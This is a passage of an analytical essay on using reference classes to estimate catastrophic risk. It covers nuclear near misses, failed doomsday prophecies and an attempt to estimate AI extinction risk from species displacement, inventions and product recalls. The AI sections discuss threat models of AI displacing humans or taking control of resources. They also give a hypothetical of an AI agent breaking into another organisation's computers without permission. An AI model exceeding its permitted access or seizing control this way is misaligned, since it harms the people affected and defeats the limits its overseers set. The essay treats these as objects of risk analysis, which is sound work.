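| Bennett's two lists | 25 | 0.35% | 1.3% |
| Baum and colleagues, without the Second World War | 59 | 0.82% | 1.3% |

If we hold the chance that each incident escalates fixed, the longest list gives a risk 59 times as high as a list containing only the Cuban missile crisis. If we instead use Laplace's rule to estimate that chance from each list, the risk is less than three times as high, and adding incidents beyond the first 25 makes almost no difference. The estimate under Laplace's rule therefore depends mostly on the number of years without a nuclear war, which we knew before counting any near misses.

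The first two steps of Hellman's model work in a similar way. If he had found ten events instead of three that could have started a Cuban crisis, their rate would have been 20% a year, but only one in ten would have led to a crisis, so the product would still be 2%. Barrett and colleagues report a weaker version of the same effect. When they assume fewer false alarms, their model gives each one a higher chance of reaching the leaders, which partly cancels the reduction.

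Both columns of the table are also calculated as if every incident on a list were equally dangerous, but longer lists usually include milder incidents. Estimating a separate chance of escalation for each incident would be better. Hellman tries this for B-59 and suggests about 25%, reasoning that one of the two officers involved wanted to fire the torpedo. But two officers are a tiny reference class, and if the calmer account is right, neither was close to firing.

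### How close, or how well protected

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from very few cases. One of its examples is a near collision between two aircraft. An airline can take it as evidence of danger, because the aircraft nearly hit each other, or as evidence of safety, because the pilots avoided a crash.

People read nuclear near misses in the same two ways. Hellman compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss that landed on tails, meaning no nuclear war. If the coin sometimes teetered on its edge first, as he thinks it did in 1962, heads is more likely than the run of tails suggests. The opposite view is that the coin has teetered many times and always landed on tails, so something must be making tails very likely.

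To decide between these readings, it helps to know how many safeguards failed in each incident and how many remained. In 1983 the satellites failed, but the radar did not repeat their error and Petrov judged the signals correctly, which is decent evidence that the safeguards worked. The incident did not test the remaining safeguards, his superiors and the Soviet leadership. On B-59, by the more alarming account, the captain had already decided to fire and only his fellow officers stopped him. If that account is true, the incident is evidence that few safeguards were left.

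Counting how many incidents got past each safeguard is more informative than counting incidents alone. Between 1977 and 1983, about one in 167 American alarms got past the first stage. If the officers at the second conference and the president at the third were each as good at stopping false alarms, American alarms would cause a nuclear war about once in 32,000 years. The average estimate by Barrett and colleagues, which covers both countries, is equivalent to one war every fifty years. Much of the difference comes from their use of a flat prior for the later stages, whereas the optimistic calculation assumes that the untested safeguards work as well as the tested one.

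That calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is unlikely in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that the American warning centre gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Agreement between any two was enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, intelligence would already point towards an attack, so one false satellite signal could be enough to produce such a warning. A thousand alarms in calm years therefore provide little evidence about what would follow an alarm during a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis.

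Changes made after an incident also matter. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link after the Cuban crisis, so leaders in a similar crisis today would have a safeguard that Kennedy and Khrushchev lacked. Hellman considers whether, given such lessons, his estimate of a one-in-three chance of a crisis is too high. He keeps it because the two later events suggest that governments had not learned enough.

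For steps that have never happened, Hellman suggests looking at other reference classes, such as failures of deterrence before nuclear weapons existed and military war games. In 2018 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, described a war game that ended in global nuclear war. Such games can reveal routes to war that planners had overlooked. They are weaker evidence about how often leaders would take those routes, because the players know nobody will die.

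### Missing incidents and changing stories

Selection effects distort the record of near misses less than the record of catastrophes, because near misses leave people alive to record them. If each incident of some kind had a 1% chance of causing a war that nobody survived, survivors' records would be missing only about one such incident in a hundred. More of the closest calls would be missing. If every war of the kind Kennedy feared would have killed everyone, the records would lack a third to a half of all crises like Cuba. Even then, survivors should not necessarily raise their estimate of the risk, as Thomas argues about the longer human record.

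Secrecy is a bigger problem. The public did not learn about the short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba until 1992, or about the submarine's torpedo until 2002. The American warning centre has not released false-alarm figures since the mid-1980s, so Barrett and colleagues had to use thirty-year-old data. Bennett notes that people involved in close calls usually have reasons to hide them and occasionally to exaggerate them. Baum and colleagues expect that they found a relatively large share of American incidents because the United States is more open than other nuclear powers, so a country with few known near misses may just be better at hiding them.

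Stories also change as people retell them. During the Cuban crisis, Secretary of State Dean Rusk is supposed to have said that the other side "just blinked" when Soviet ships stopped short of the blockade. The ships carrying missiles had turned back the day before. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, the Soviet Union sent what was probably a nuclear-powered submarine to the Bay of Bengal. Later reports that it carried nuclear weapons seem to come from misunderstanding the phrase "nuclear submarine".

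Accounts of the 1973 Arab–Israeli war differ even more. Early reports claimed that Prime Minister Golda Meir had authorised assembling thirteen nuclear weapons for use against Egyptian and Syrian targets. According to later testimony, her defence minister proposed a demonstration explosion at an unoccupied site and she refused. The war meets Bennett's definition on either account, but thirteen assembled bombs would imply a much higher chance of escalation than a rejected proposal.

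## Failed prophecies of doom

People have predicted an imminent doomsday at least since the time of the Hebrew prophets, and none of these predictions has come true. A sceptic can treat them as a reference class and conclude that the next one is unlikely to come true either. The argument is more persuasive because the failures are varied. Preachers, biologists and computer programmers have all predicted disaster by different methods, so a forecaster with another method needs a good reason to expect a better result.

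The psychologist Steven Pinker (2018), in *Enlightenment Now*, cites a collection of more than seventy false predictions with deadlines spread over several decades. He infers that forecasters are "biased toward scaring people".

### Three prophecies

William Miller, an American Baptist preacher, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843. His followers later settled on 22 October 1844, and thousands of them waited for it. Christ did not return, and Adventists still call that day the Great Disappointment.

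In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the zoologist Paul Ehrlich argued that humanity would outgrow what the Earth could support, and that mass starvation and collapse would follow within the 1970s. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and food is more abundant. In an essay adapted from his own book, Pinker credits better farming, the spread of democracy and a fall in family size as countries escaped poverty.

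The third prophecy concerned the Y2K bug. Early programmers had saved memory by storing only the last two digits of each year, so in 2000 some programs would read the year as 1900. Experts warned that bank balances would vanish, planes would crash and missiles would launch on their own. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong.

He says the Y2K panic shows how prone people are to delusions of this kind, but he regards nuclear war and climate change as real dangers.

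Ben Landau-Taylor applies the argument more broadly in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which covers fears from bombers between the world wars to AI today. In the recurring pattern he describes, scholars identify something that would destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme, and some describe how it could happen within a decade or two. Activists and journalists then drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original idea. He concedes that each prediction still has to be judged on its merits.

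One version of this argument, common in online debates, treats every belief in the coming of a new world, good or bad, as one class with a success rate of zero. But the rate is zero only if the class leaves out farming and the Industrial Revolution. Anyone who predicted in 1750 that machines would transform ordinary life would have been right.

### What counts as a failure

A prediction can fail only if it has a deadline, and "technology will one day destroy civilisation" has none. Predictions that give a probability are also hard to prove wrong, as Pinker admits. Suppose twenty forecasters each gave a 5% chance to a different, unrelated disaster. Even if all twenty figures were correct, there would be a 36% chance that none of the disasters happened.

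Predictions also overlap, so seventy people who predict the same war by the same date provide only one test. Pinker notes that nuclear terrorism has never happened despite forty years of expert predictions, but this is a single forty-year record, however many experts made them. It is good evidence against the view that an attack was more likely than not in each decade, because four decades without one would then have had a chance of about 6% at most. But if the true chance were 5% per decade, forty years without an attack would be 81% likely.

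Other predictions are conditional. Landau-Taylor's list of failures includes nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight and cause mass famine. There has been no such war, so that prediction has not been tested. He also cites evidence that smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as high as predicted, and that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the stratosphere sooner than the models implied. If he is right about the smoke, that is a much better reason to doubt nuclear winter than the failure of earlier prophecies is.

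### Prophecies of extinction

Only survivors can look back at prophecies of human extinction, so they will always find an unbroken run of failures, whether such prophecies are right one time in a thousand or one time in ten. Some people conclude that we can learn nothing from the run.

That goes too far if, as Thomas argues, survival is itself evidence of low risk. Suppose there had been 200 independent prophecies of extinction, each with a 10% chance of being right. Humanity's chance of surviving them all would have been less than one in a billion, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. But if each had a one in a thousand chance, humanity would have had an 82% chance of surviving all 200, so the run of failures is very weak evidence against a rate that low.

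It is also what we should expect to see just before the first correct prophecy of extinction, because every earlier one must have failed.

None of this excuses Ehrlich or the Y2K experts, because billions of people would have survived the disasters they predicted and could have confirmed the predictions. For catastrophes of that size, we can look for predictions that came true as well as ones that didn't.

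### Warnings that came true

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts eleven events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. That is a rate of about 2% a year, or 0.2% for events that killed at least 10%. Such disasters are common enough for people to have predicted some of them.

In a 1932 debate on disarmament, the British MP Frederick Seymour Cocks said that if the effort failed, nations would rearm and go to war "until civilisation cracks beneath the strain". Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. War began seven years later, and air forces bombed London, Dresden and Tokyo.

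Whether these warnings came true depends on how severe a disaster must be to count. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity, so Cocks was right if the threshold is killing at least 1%. Landau-Taylor counts the interwar prophets as wrong because civilisation survived and even Hiroshima regained its pre-war population within about a decade. That is a fair reading of their exact words, but it would be odd to call one of the deadliest events in history a false alarm.

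The 1974 warning about CFCs, which the discovery of the ozone hole bore out, is a clearer success.

### Warnings that people acted on

The ozone warning was also a self-defeating prediction, one that fails because people believe it and act on it. Because governments phased out CFCs, someone who looks only at the outcome could easily mistake the warning for a false alarm.

Landau-Taylor arguably makes this mistake about pollution. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book, warned that growing industrial waste could make the world uninhabitable. He counts this forecast as a failure because industry was able to clean up its waste. By his own account, though, most wealthy countries made companies do so during the 1970s, at considerable expense. The forecast described what would happen if emissions kept growing, and governments kept them from growing as they had.

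But "people acted on it" could excuse almost any failed prophecy, so the excuse needs evidence that the action made a difference. Pinker offers a good test for Y2K. If the repairs had prevented a disaster, countries and businesses that made none should have suffered, but he says they had no problems. He therefore doubts that the programmers who took credit had prevented a disaster.

The comparison is imperfect because a small business that did nothing may have used software that its supplier had already fixed, and its bank may have spent heavily on repairs. Pinker's evidence still makes the worst predictions look badly exaggerated, though it is less convincing about the banks.

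Ehrlich's forecast failed mainly because he expected farmers to grow less food and families to have more children than they did. It is harder to argue that his warning averted the disaster, because plant breeders were already developing more productive crops before his book came out, and families would probably have become smaller as incomes rose even if no one had read it.

### Fears about coffee

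Some people defend new technology by listing old scares. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) describes the podcast *Pessimists Archive*, whose episodes catalogue unjustified fears of the telephone, the bicycle and the novel. Pinker has called the podcast "invaluable" for putting modern panics about technology in perspective. Another favourite example is coffee, which rulers once feared because coffee houses attracted rebels.

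Daniel Jeffries has defended the coffee argument, and the blogger Scott Alexander criticised it in 2024. The basic criticism is that one harmless scare shows only that some scares are harmless, which everybody already knew. People worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, and nobody has shown that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers.

Adding more scares to the list doesn't help estimate how often warnings come true if someone chose the scares because they were harmless. A podcast about unjustified fears will include no justified ones, however common those are. To estimate that rate, someone would have to collect warnings without knowing how they turned out, and then check each one.

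The same criticism applies to a popular argument on the other side. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day. This shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong to call something impossible, but it doesn't show how often that happens or that any particular invention is possible.

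Perhaps the best defence of the coffee argument is that it appeals to a rule of thumb. Most people can't check a technical warning for themselves, but they know from experience that strangers who stand to gain from the alarm they raise are usually wrong. The coffee example reminds them of this, so it doesn't have to prove anything by itself. The rule is sensible for someone who knows nothing else about a warning. It becomes less useful once that person can examine the evidence, or if the people giving the warning have more to lose than to gain.

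Another defence is to compare past warnings instead of just counting them. Collins and Collins, in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, look for differences between accurate and inaccurate predictions of doom, and stress that legitimate concerns come with actionable solutions. This test seems better at identifying useful warnings than true ones. The warning about CFCs would pass, since manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, but a warning about an asteroid too large to deflect would fail even if it were true.

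algon33, in *The Doomers Were Right*, answers the coffee argument differently, by giving an imaginary sceptic a list of old scares and then checking them. Coffee houses did help revolutionaries to organise, machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people memorise less. The essay's author chose these examples, so they are no fairer a sample than the podcast's, and they show only that the predicted changes happened. Losing the habit of memorising epic poems is not a catastrophe, and many people would consider some of the revolutions an improvement.

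### Counting the prophecies

A sceptic with a fair list could turn it into a probability using the Jeffreys prior, which after $n$ failures gives the next prophecy a $0.5/(n+1)$ chance of being right. The table applies this formula to three lists, with counts invented for illustration because nobody has agreed on a real list. The last column gives the success rate at which a list of that length would have only a 1% chance of containing no successes.

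| Prophecies included (illustrative) | Number | Chance that the next is right | Rate with a 1% chance of no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 0.25% | 2.3% |
| Those not based on religion | 40 | 1.2% | 11% |
| Those with serious scientific backing | 5 | 8.3% | 60% |

The estimate rises more than thirtyfold as the list shrinks, although the new prophecy stays the same. Freitas-Groff's counts of threatening inventions differed for the same reason, but by less.

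There is a good case for leaving out the religious prophecies. Landau-Taylor points out that Christian millenarian movements expected Christ to turn society into a permanent utopia, which is different from expecting technology to destroy it. He finds almost no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before the First World War. Miller's prophecy also rested on a misreading of the Book of Daniel, so its failure is no reason to doubt a forecast based on a chemist's measurements.

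The criterion of "serious scientific backing" is harder to apply fairly. Ehrlich was a scientist and many educated people believed him, even if his science is easy to dismiss in hindsight. Excluding predictions because they failed would make the remaining list look better than it should. A fair test would use only what people could have known when the prediction was made, and Ehrlich and the Y2K programmers would probably pass it.

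A single fulfilled prophecy triples the estimate by raising the numerator from 0.5 to 1.5. For a list of five scientific warnings, the estimate rises from 8.3% to 25%. Someone estimating the chance of a serious global disaster might reasonably count the CFC warning as fulfilled, but someone estimating the chance of extinction could not.

### Unreliable prophets and real dangers

Pinker's inference about forecasters is more modest than the claim that the world is safe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, separates the two. Let $H$ mean that a hazard is real, and $W$ that forecasters warn of it. Then

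$$\frac{P(H\mid W)}{P(\neg H\mid W)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(W\mid H)}{P(W\mid \neg H)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds that the hazard is real before anyone warns of it, based on evidence such as physics or accident records. The second is how much more likely forecasters are to warn of a real hazard than of a harmless one. A history of false alarms mainly affects the second fraction, because it shows that forecasters often warn of harmless things.

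Suppose that a new technology has a 1% chance of being catastrophic before any warnings are considered. A warning from careful forecasters, who warn about 90% of catastrophic technologies and 5% of harmless ones, raises the probability to about 15%. The same warning from alarmists, who warn about 90% of both, leaves it at 1%.

The alarmists' bad record is therefore a reason to ignore their warning and go back to 1%, but not to go any lower. A lower estimate would be justified only if forecasters warned of a smaller share of real hazards than of harmless ones. Some sceptics suggest they do, arguing that the biggest disasters usually surprise everyone. If forecasters warned of 30% of real hazards and 90% of harmless ones, a warning would reduce the probability from 1% to 0.34%. But a list of failed prophecies can't establish that pattern, because it leaves out the disasters that nobody predicted.

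This also explains why the 0.25% in the table is a poor estimate for a new hazard. It is an average for hazards that people have warned about, including many that were very unlikely to begin with. Using it for a new technology assumes that the technology is about as unlikely to be dangerous as those hazards were.

Pinker gives several reasons to expect too many warnings. People overestimate dangers that they can easily imagine, pay more attention to bad news and tend to see pessimists as serious and responsible. He adds that false alarms can do harm, as when the United States expanded its nuclear arsenal in the 1960s because of an imaginary Soviet lead in missiles. These are good reasons to check warnings carefully, but they apply equally to warnings of real and imaginary hazards, so they don't help us distinguish between the two.

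Although Landau-Taylor is very critical of the prophets, he thinks the danger itself has grown. He accepts the view, common after the First World War, that technology becomes more destructive over time, and says we are surely closer to a technological apocalypse than people were in 1918. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, worries that exaggerated claims about AI could leave people unprepared when human-level AI does arrive, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. False alarms are a good reason to stop trusting the people who raise them, but they don't change how large the danger is.

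Failed prophecies provide some evidence about hazards because each one marks a period that humanity survived, but the 200,000-year survival record already includes that evidence. The record would include 22 October 1844 even if Miller's followers had not expected the world to end that day. Treating their disappointment as further evidence that the world is safe would count the same day twice.

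## Many reference classes for one hazard: advanced AI

An AI that outperformed people at almost everything would be an invention, a commercial product and perhaps something like a new species. Like John Smith, it belongs to a different reference class under each description. Freitas-Groff's 2023 study, in which counts of threatening inventions gave extinction rates from 0.61% to 6.3%, also used several other classes. It seems to be the fullest attempt to estimate a single unprecedented risk from many classes. He calls it a "rough, non-academic exercise", though it won a $37,500 second prize in a contest on AI held that year by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

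He concludes that the classes support anything from a 1 in 10,000 to a 1 in 6 chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2070, though he means this only as a prior.

### Combining the classes

Freitas-Groff collected several measures of two outcomes, extinction and the capture of resources. Where he could, he estimated them over ten years, fifty years and the whole event. He started with equal weights, reduced them for measures that largely duplicated one another, and made some further changes by judgement. He gave the most weight to cases where a more capable species displaced another, then to other extinction threats, and far less to everything else.

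He then averaged the results in two ways. The arithmetic mean adds up the weighted probabilities. The geometric mean multiplies the weighted odds. If $p_i$ is the estimate from measure $i$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to one, the combined probability $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\prod_i\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}.$$

Suppose one measure gives 50% and another, with equal weight, gives 0.005%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, but the geometric mean is 0.5%. A single estimate of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so he replaced zeros with the next lowest estimate.

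Across all the classes, the arithmetic mean of the estimates for extinction within fifty years is 3.75%, more than a hundred times the geometric mean of 0.032%. Which is better depends on what the weights mean. If each weight is the probability that a class is the right guide, the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean makes more sense if the estimates are noisy measurements of one quantity. Choosing between classes as different as mammoths and faulty cars is closer to the first case, so 3.75% seems the better summary. However, one high estimate can dominate the arithmetic mean, which was Grilo's objection to averaging curves for war.

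The table shows his estimates for extinction within fifty years.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species displaced by a more capable one | 0 | 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Past inventions | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Product defects | 0.00000002% | 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| Damage from AI systems to date | 0 | 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
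| Known extinction threats | 0 | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |

The known threats include asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and engineered disease. The highest estimate comes from extending Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power law for bioterrorism to eight billion deaths and dropping their separate allowance for survivors. The lowest nonzero estimate is a 1 in $10^{660}$ chance per year that the vacuum of space collapses.

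This class consists of other people's estimates rather than past events, so any errors in those estimates carry over. He also left out Toby Ord's figures for man-made hazards because they rest on judgement, which keeps the class more empirical but excludes estimates for some of the hazards most like AI. He thinks the class probably gives too low a figure for AI, because an accident is unlikely to kill everyone, whereas a system pursuing a goal might.

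The estimates for product defects differ by a factor of nearly three billion because they measure different things. The highest is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years. The lowest is the chance that meat comes from a recalled batch and kills the person who eats it. The estimates between them are the 8.2% of car models recalled for a fault that could kill and the 1.35% of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons.

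These rates are relevant to extinction risk only if a serious fault in a superhuman AI would kill everyone. Some people believe that, so Freitas-Groff gives the class some weight, but he considers it one of the least informative. Recalls also become more common when regulators are stricter, so products could look more dangerous in a more cautious society.

### Damage from AI so far

The record of harm from existing AI systems looks like more direct evidence. He used incidents from 1982 to 2023 in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of such harm. He then fitted curves to the death tolls and extended them to eight billion deaths. He had very little data to fit, since at most a few dozen incidents had killed anyone, and he thinks fewer than ten is the most reasonable count.

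He tried twelve combinations of curve and death count. Nine gave a yearly chance of zero. The other three used a Pareto distribution, a power law, and the highest gave about 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the twelve passed a statistical test of fit. As in Grilo's work on wars, the answer depends mostly on the type of curve, and there is far less data here for choosing one.

The published figures also contain a mistake, since the geometric mean of 0.139% can't be higher than the maximum of 0.104%. The maximum seems to be the ten-year figure copied into the fifty-year row, because multiplying the yearly maximum by fifty gives about 0.52%.

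Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one AI system. The study also looks at "critical" incidents, which kill many people, seriously disrupt a country or the world, or nearly do so. Of AI companies since 1982, 0.034% had such an incident, compared with 11% of major AI companies. If as many AI companies were founded again, with the same rate for each, the chance of at least one critical incident would be 99%. The danger therefore depends on how many systems people deploy and how dangerous each one is. Freitas-Groff found that treating every company, patent or publication as a separate source of risk raised his estimate of extinction risk by one or two orders of magnitude.

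The data end in 2023, so they contain little or nothing about AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Adding later incidents would not necessarily help. Suppose an agent breaks into another organisation's computers without permission and nobody dies. The intrusion could count as critical if it caused enough disruption, but it would add nothing to the death tolls he uses to estimate extinction risk. It would be more useful as a near miss, like Concorde's burst tyres, because it is evidence of whether AI systems stay within the limits people set for them. An estimator would then have to judge how likely such an intrusion is to escalate, as with nuclear false alarms.

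### When a more capable species arrives

Bostrom points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that our fate could come to depend on machines in the same way. To turn this comparison into a rate, Freitas-Groff asks what share of species died out after a more capable species appeared.

His highest figures are for megafauna, large animals such as mammoths. Half of all megafauna species and 67% of megafauna genera disappeared between about 38,000 and 2,000 BCE, soon after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight living great ape species, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The share of megafauna species lost is 6.25% when averaged over all eight, and 0.11% when averaged over about 450 primate species.

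Intelligence alone isn't enough to displace other species. In a passage that Freitas-Groff quotes, Joe Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. This is a reason to doubt the 50%, but not a good reason to average over primates. Humans seem to have crossed some threshold that chimpanzees have not. If a superhuman AI would also be past that threshold, the right class contains only humans, and we can't estimate from one member how often such a newcomer causes extinctions. Counting the many species lost to humans doesn't solve this problem, because they all met the same newcomer.

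Island birds provide more independent cases, since people have introduced many kinds of mammal to many islands. Each additional predator species raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eating mammals had no measurable effect. Both groups were new to the islands, so a newcomer's diet seems to matter more than its novelty. But rats are not much like a superintelligence, and an island bird species, unlike humans, may live on only one island.

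The megafauna record also suggests that the speed of arrival matters. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of megafauna died out, versus 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff compares this to the fear that AI will improve too quickly for people to respond. He also mentions two much simpler organisms, cyanobacteria, which may have caused a global freeze, and burrowing worms, which may have wiped out much of earlier animal life. Neither was intelligent, so some of the danger in the analogy may come from any sudden and powerful change to an environment.

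The human-caused extinctions took thousands of years, so using them to estimate risk over fifty years requires another assumption. He compares the total computation that human brains had performed by the time the megafauna died out with the amount that future AI might perform, and by this measure AI could catch up within fifty years. He also gives some weight to the possibility that AI would take as long as a biological species, in which case these measures would put the risk within fifty years at about zero. That seems wise, because a machine that thinks quickly might still have to wait for people to build factories or for experiments to finish. The result is quite sensitive to these choices, and a more detailed section of the study gives a mean of 8.24% where the summary gives 6.69%.

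### Neanderthals and the question of cause

Extinct human relatives are arguably a closer match than mammoths. They used tools and probably competed with *Homo sapiens* for much the same food and territory, as people might compete with AI for land and energy. Freitas-Groff considered adding them as a class but decided that the base rate was too unclear. He counted about eighteen species in the genus *Homo* and noted that our species may have driven one of them, the Neanderthals, extinct. That gives a base rate of 5.6%, close to his mean for species in general.

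That denominator is doubtful, however, because many of those species disappeared before *Homo sapiens* could have threatened them. Their extinction is not evidence of what happens when a more capable relative arrives. If five were still alive when our species began to spread (a purely illustrative number), displacing one would give a rate of 20% and displacing all five would give 100%. None of the other species survives today, so the dispute is about why they died out.

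He reads the literature as giving the most support to climate change as the main cause of extinctions in the genus. He also does not count a species as extinct in the relevant sense if it merged with ours by interbreeding, which makes the Neanderthals a less clear case. If climate or interbreeding explains their disappearance, the count of displaced species falls from one to zero.

Researchers have also blamed the climate for the loss of the megafauna, but he accepts that humans were responsible. The heaviest losses came on continents where humans were new, which supports his view. The dispute also affects the final estimate less than averaging over primates does. Even if climate caused half of the losses, the share due to humans would fall only from 50% to 25%, while the averaging reduces it 450-fold.

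The most important feature of the displacement analogy is that a more capable newcomer may take what others need without caring what happens to them. An AI probably wouldn't harm people through disease or hunting, but Freitas-Groff argues that these are only particular forms of this general pattern. This is reasonable, but a rate can only be estimated from the particular cases, and their rates depend on things like how fast mammoths bred. The analogy is weakest on the relationship between the two sides. Unlike the animals that humans displaced, people can design the newcomer, test it before release and decide how many copies to make, though they may do all of these things badly.

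### Control instead of extinction

The estimates are much higher when the outcome is the share of resources that AI would control instead of extinction. His prior is then between 5% and 60%. For the first fifty years, the arithmetic mean is 15.7%, about four times the arithmetic mean for extinction, and the geometric mean is 25.8%, about 800 times the geometric mean for extinction.

Part of the increase comes from governments and corporations, a class with no extinction estimate. He includes them because they combine many minds and so are arguably more intelligent than any individual. US government spending equals about 44% of the economy, and corporations hold more than half of the world's assets. His average for this class is 20% after he adjusts for how quickly AI might act. The obvious problem is that people own corporations and, in many countries, choose their governments. He considered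 using the disappearance of minority languages or self-employment to measure extinction, but decided that these mostly reflect people being absorbed into larger groups.

Other measures of control vary just as much. Humans use about half the world's land, but humans and the organisms they have domesticated make up 0.016% of its living matter. He also extends trends in automation to forecast AI's share of the economy. The published mean for that class (30.5%) is below the minimum (34.3%), so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

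He suggests that the risk of existential catastrophe, including a permanent loss of human power, should lie between his figures for extinction and for control. The lower limit is sound, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. The upper limit is less secure, because an expected share of 20% could mean that AI is certain to control a fifth of all resources, or that it has a one in five chance of controlling all of them. People might also direct what AI does with the resources, and he acknowledges that AI control could improve humanity's prospects. The range of 5% to 60% is therefore a better guide to how important AI may become than to how dangerous it is.

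### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superhuman AI, uses the phrase "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side answers the other's reference class with a different one. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, one side puts self-improving AI among beliefs in the coming of a new world, all of which supposedly failed. The economist Robin Hanson puts it in a series of transitions to faster growth that includes the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and infers that the economy would next double every week or two. Yudkowsky's own class has two members, the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design. He concludes from it only that people who expect things to continue roughly as before will look far too conservative. Supporters of whichever forecast comes true can say afterwards that AI belonged in their class all along.

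Yudkowsky accepts that base rates work well for some predictions. If a student finished the last three assignments a day or two before the deadline, the student will probably finish the next one just as close to the deadline, whatever they promise. The new assignment resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble each other. Mammoths, recalled cars and self-improving AI don't resemble each other in this way, so he prefers to reason about causes and make only weak, vague predictions. Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion with a base rate, and that concepts such as "intelligence" need a track record too. His point about track records is fair, because nobody has yet been able to check causal predictions about a superhuman AI either.

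Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection informative but not very damaging. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. He says only the megafauna give a chance of extinction in the middle or upper double digits, but the recall rate for car models does too, although nobody would seriously use it as an extinction rate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Yudkowsky and hold that existential risk from AI has no reference class.

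Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the phrase "outside view" is part of the trouble. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* explains that an outside view bases a prediction on similar past situations, while an inside view bases it on the details of the problem. In June 2021 Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using both phrases. He had heard people use "outside view" for many other methods, including deferring to experts, extending a trend and dismissing a claim because it sounds like science fiction. Good evidence supports predictions from genuine reference classes in some settings, and he worried that people gave the other methods undue credit because they shared the name. He recommended naming the method instead, and calling a comparison an analogy if it rests on few cases or loose similarities.

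Kokotajlo was also responding to the argument that people must rely on outside views because nobody has seen an advanced AI take off. He thinks this is backwards, because outside views would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from.

A milder remedy would be to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", since there is rarely only one. Defenders of the phrase also point out that forecasters of ordinary political events benefit from using reference classes even though they have many to choose from. But those forecasters soon find out whether they were right, so they can learn which classes work. Another objection to Kokotajlo's proposal is that people would relabel their favourite analogies as reference classes. He thinks the more specific term would still help, because it would prompt others to ask which class someone has chosen and why.

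## How far the estimates swing, and whether any rule can choose between them

The table below puts figures from the six cases side by side, which makes the choice of reference class easier to judge. The last column marks which figures give the chance of human extinction per century, because a rate per invention or per prophecy measures something else.

| Reference class | Outcome counted | Period or trial | Figure | Extinction per century? |
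|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal species | A species dies out | Century | 0.00023% to 0.018% | Yes |
| Human survival over 200,000 years | Humans die out | Century | 0.05% | Yes |
| Human survival since 1945 | Humans die out | Century | 55% | Yes |
| Wars between states | A war with eight billion battle deaths | Century | 0.1% to 19% | Roughly, for war alone |
| Threatening inventions | Extinction within 50 years of an invention | Invention | 0.61% to 6.3% | No |
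| Nuclear near misses (Hellman, 2008) | Full-scale nuclear war after a crisis over Cuba | Century | 2% to 39% | No |
| Failed prophecies (invented counts) | The next prophecy comes true | Prophecy | 0.25% to 8.3% | No |
| Mixed classes for advanced AI | AI causes human extinction | Until 2070 | 0.01% to 17% | No |

The comparable figures range from 0.00023% to 55%, a factor of about 240,000. Even these cover different causes, because the mammals in the fossil record faced no weapons and the war figure includes only war.

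Comparing the other rows with the first four requires another number. At 0.61% per threatening invention, the risk for the century is 0.61% if one such invention appears and 11.5% if twenty do. Converting Hellman's range requires the probability that a nuclear war would kill everyone, which his model does not estimate. The AI range covers only one hazard and less than half a century. The prophecies can't sensibly be converted, because nobody knows how many independent ones to expect in a century and many weren't about extinction.

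### Four choices behind the spread

An estimate can change enormously depending on which cases are included in the class. Freitas-Groff calculated a rate of 50% from the megafauna extinctions when he counted only humans as the newcomer, and 0.11% from the same extinctions when he averaged over all primates.

People who agree on the cases can still count them differently. Grouping 81 threatening inventions into nine categories raises the rate from 0.61% to 5.0%. This choice matters least, because the total risk stays about the same if the estimator counts future inventions the same way.

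Moving the start of the record from 200,000 years ago to 1945 multiplies the estimated risk by about 1,100, the largest single swing in the table.

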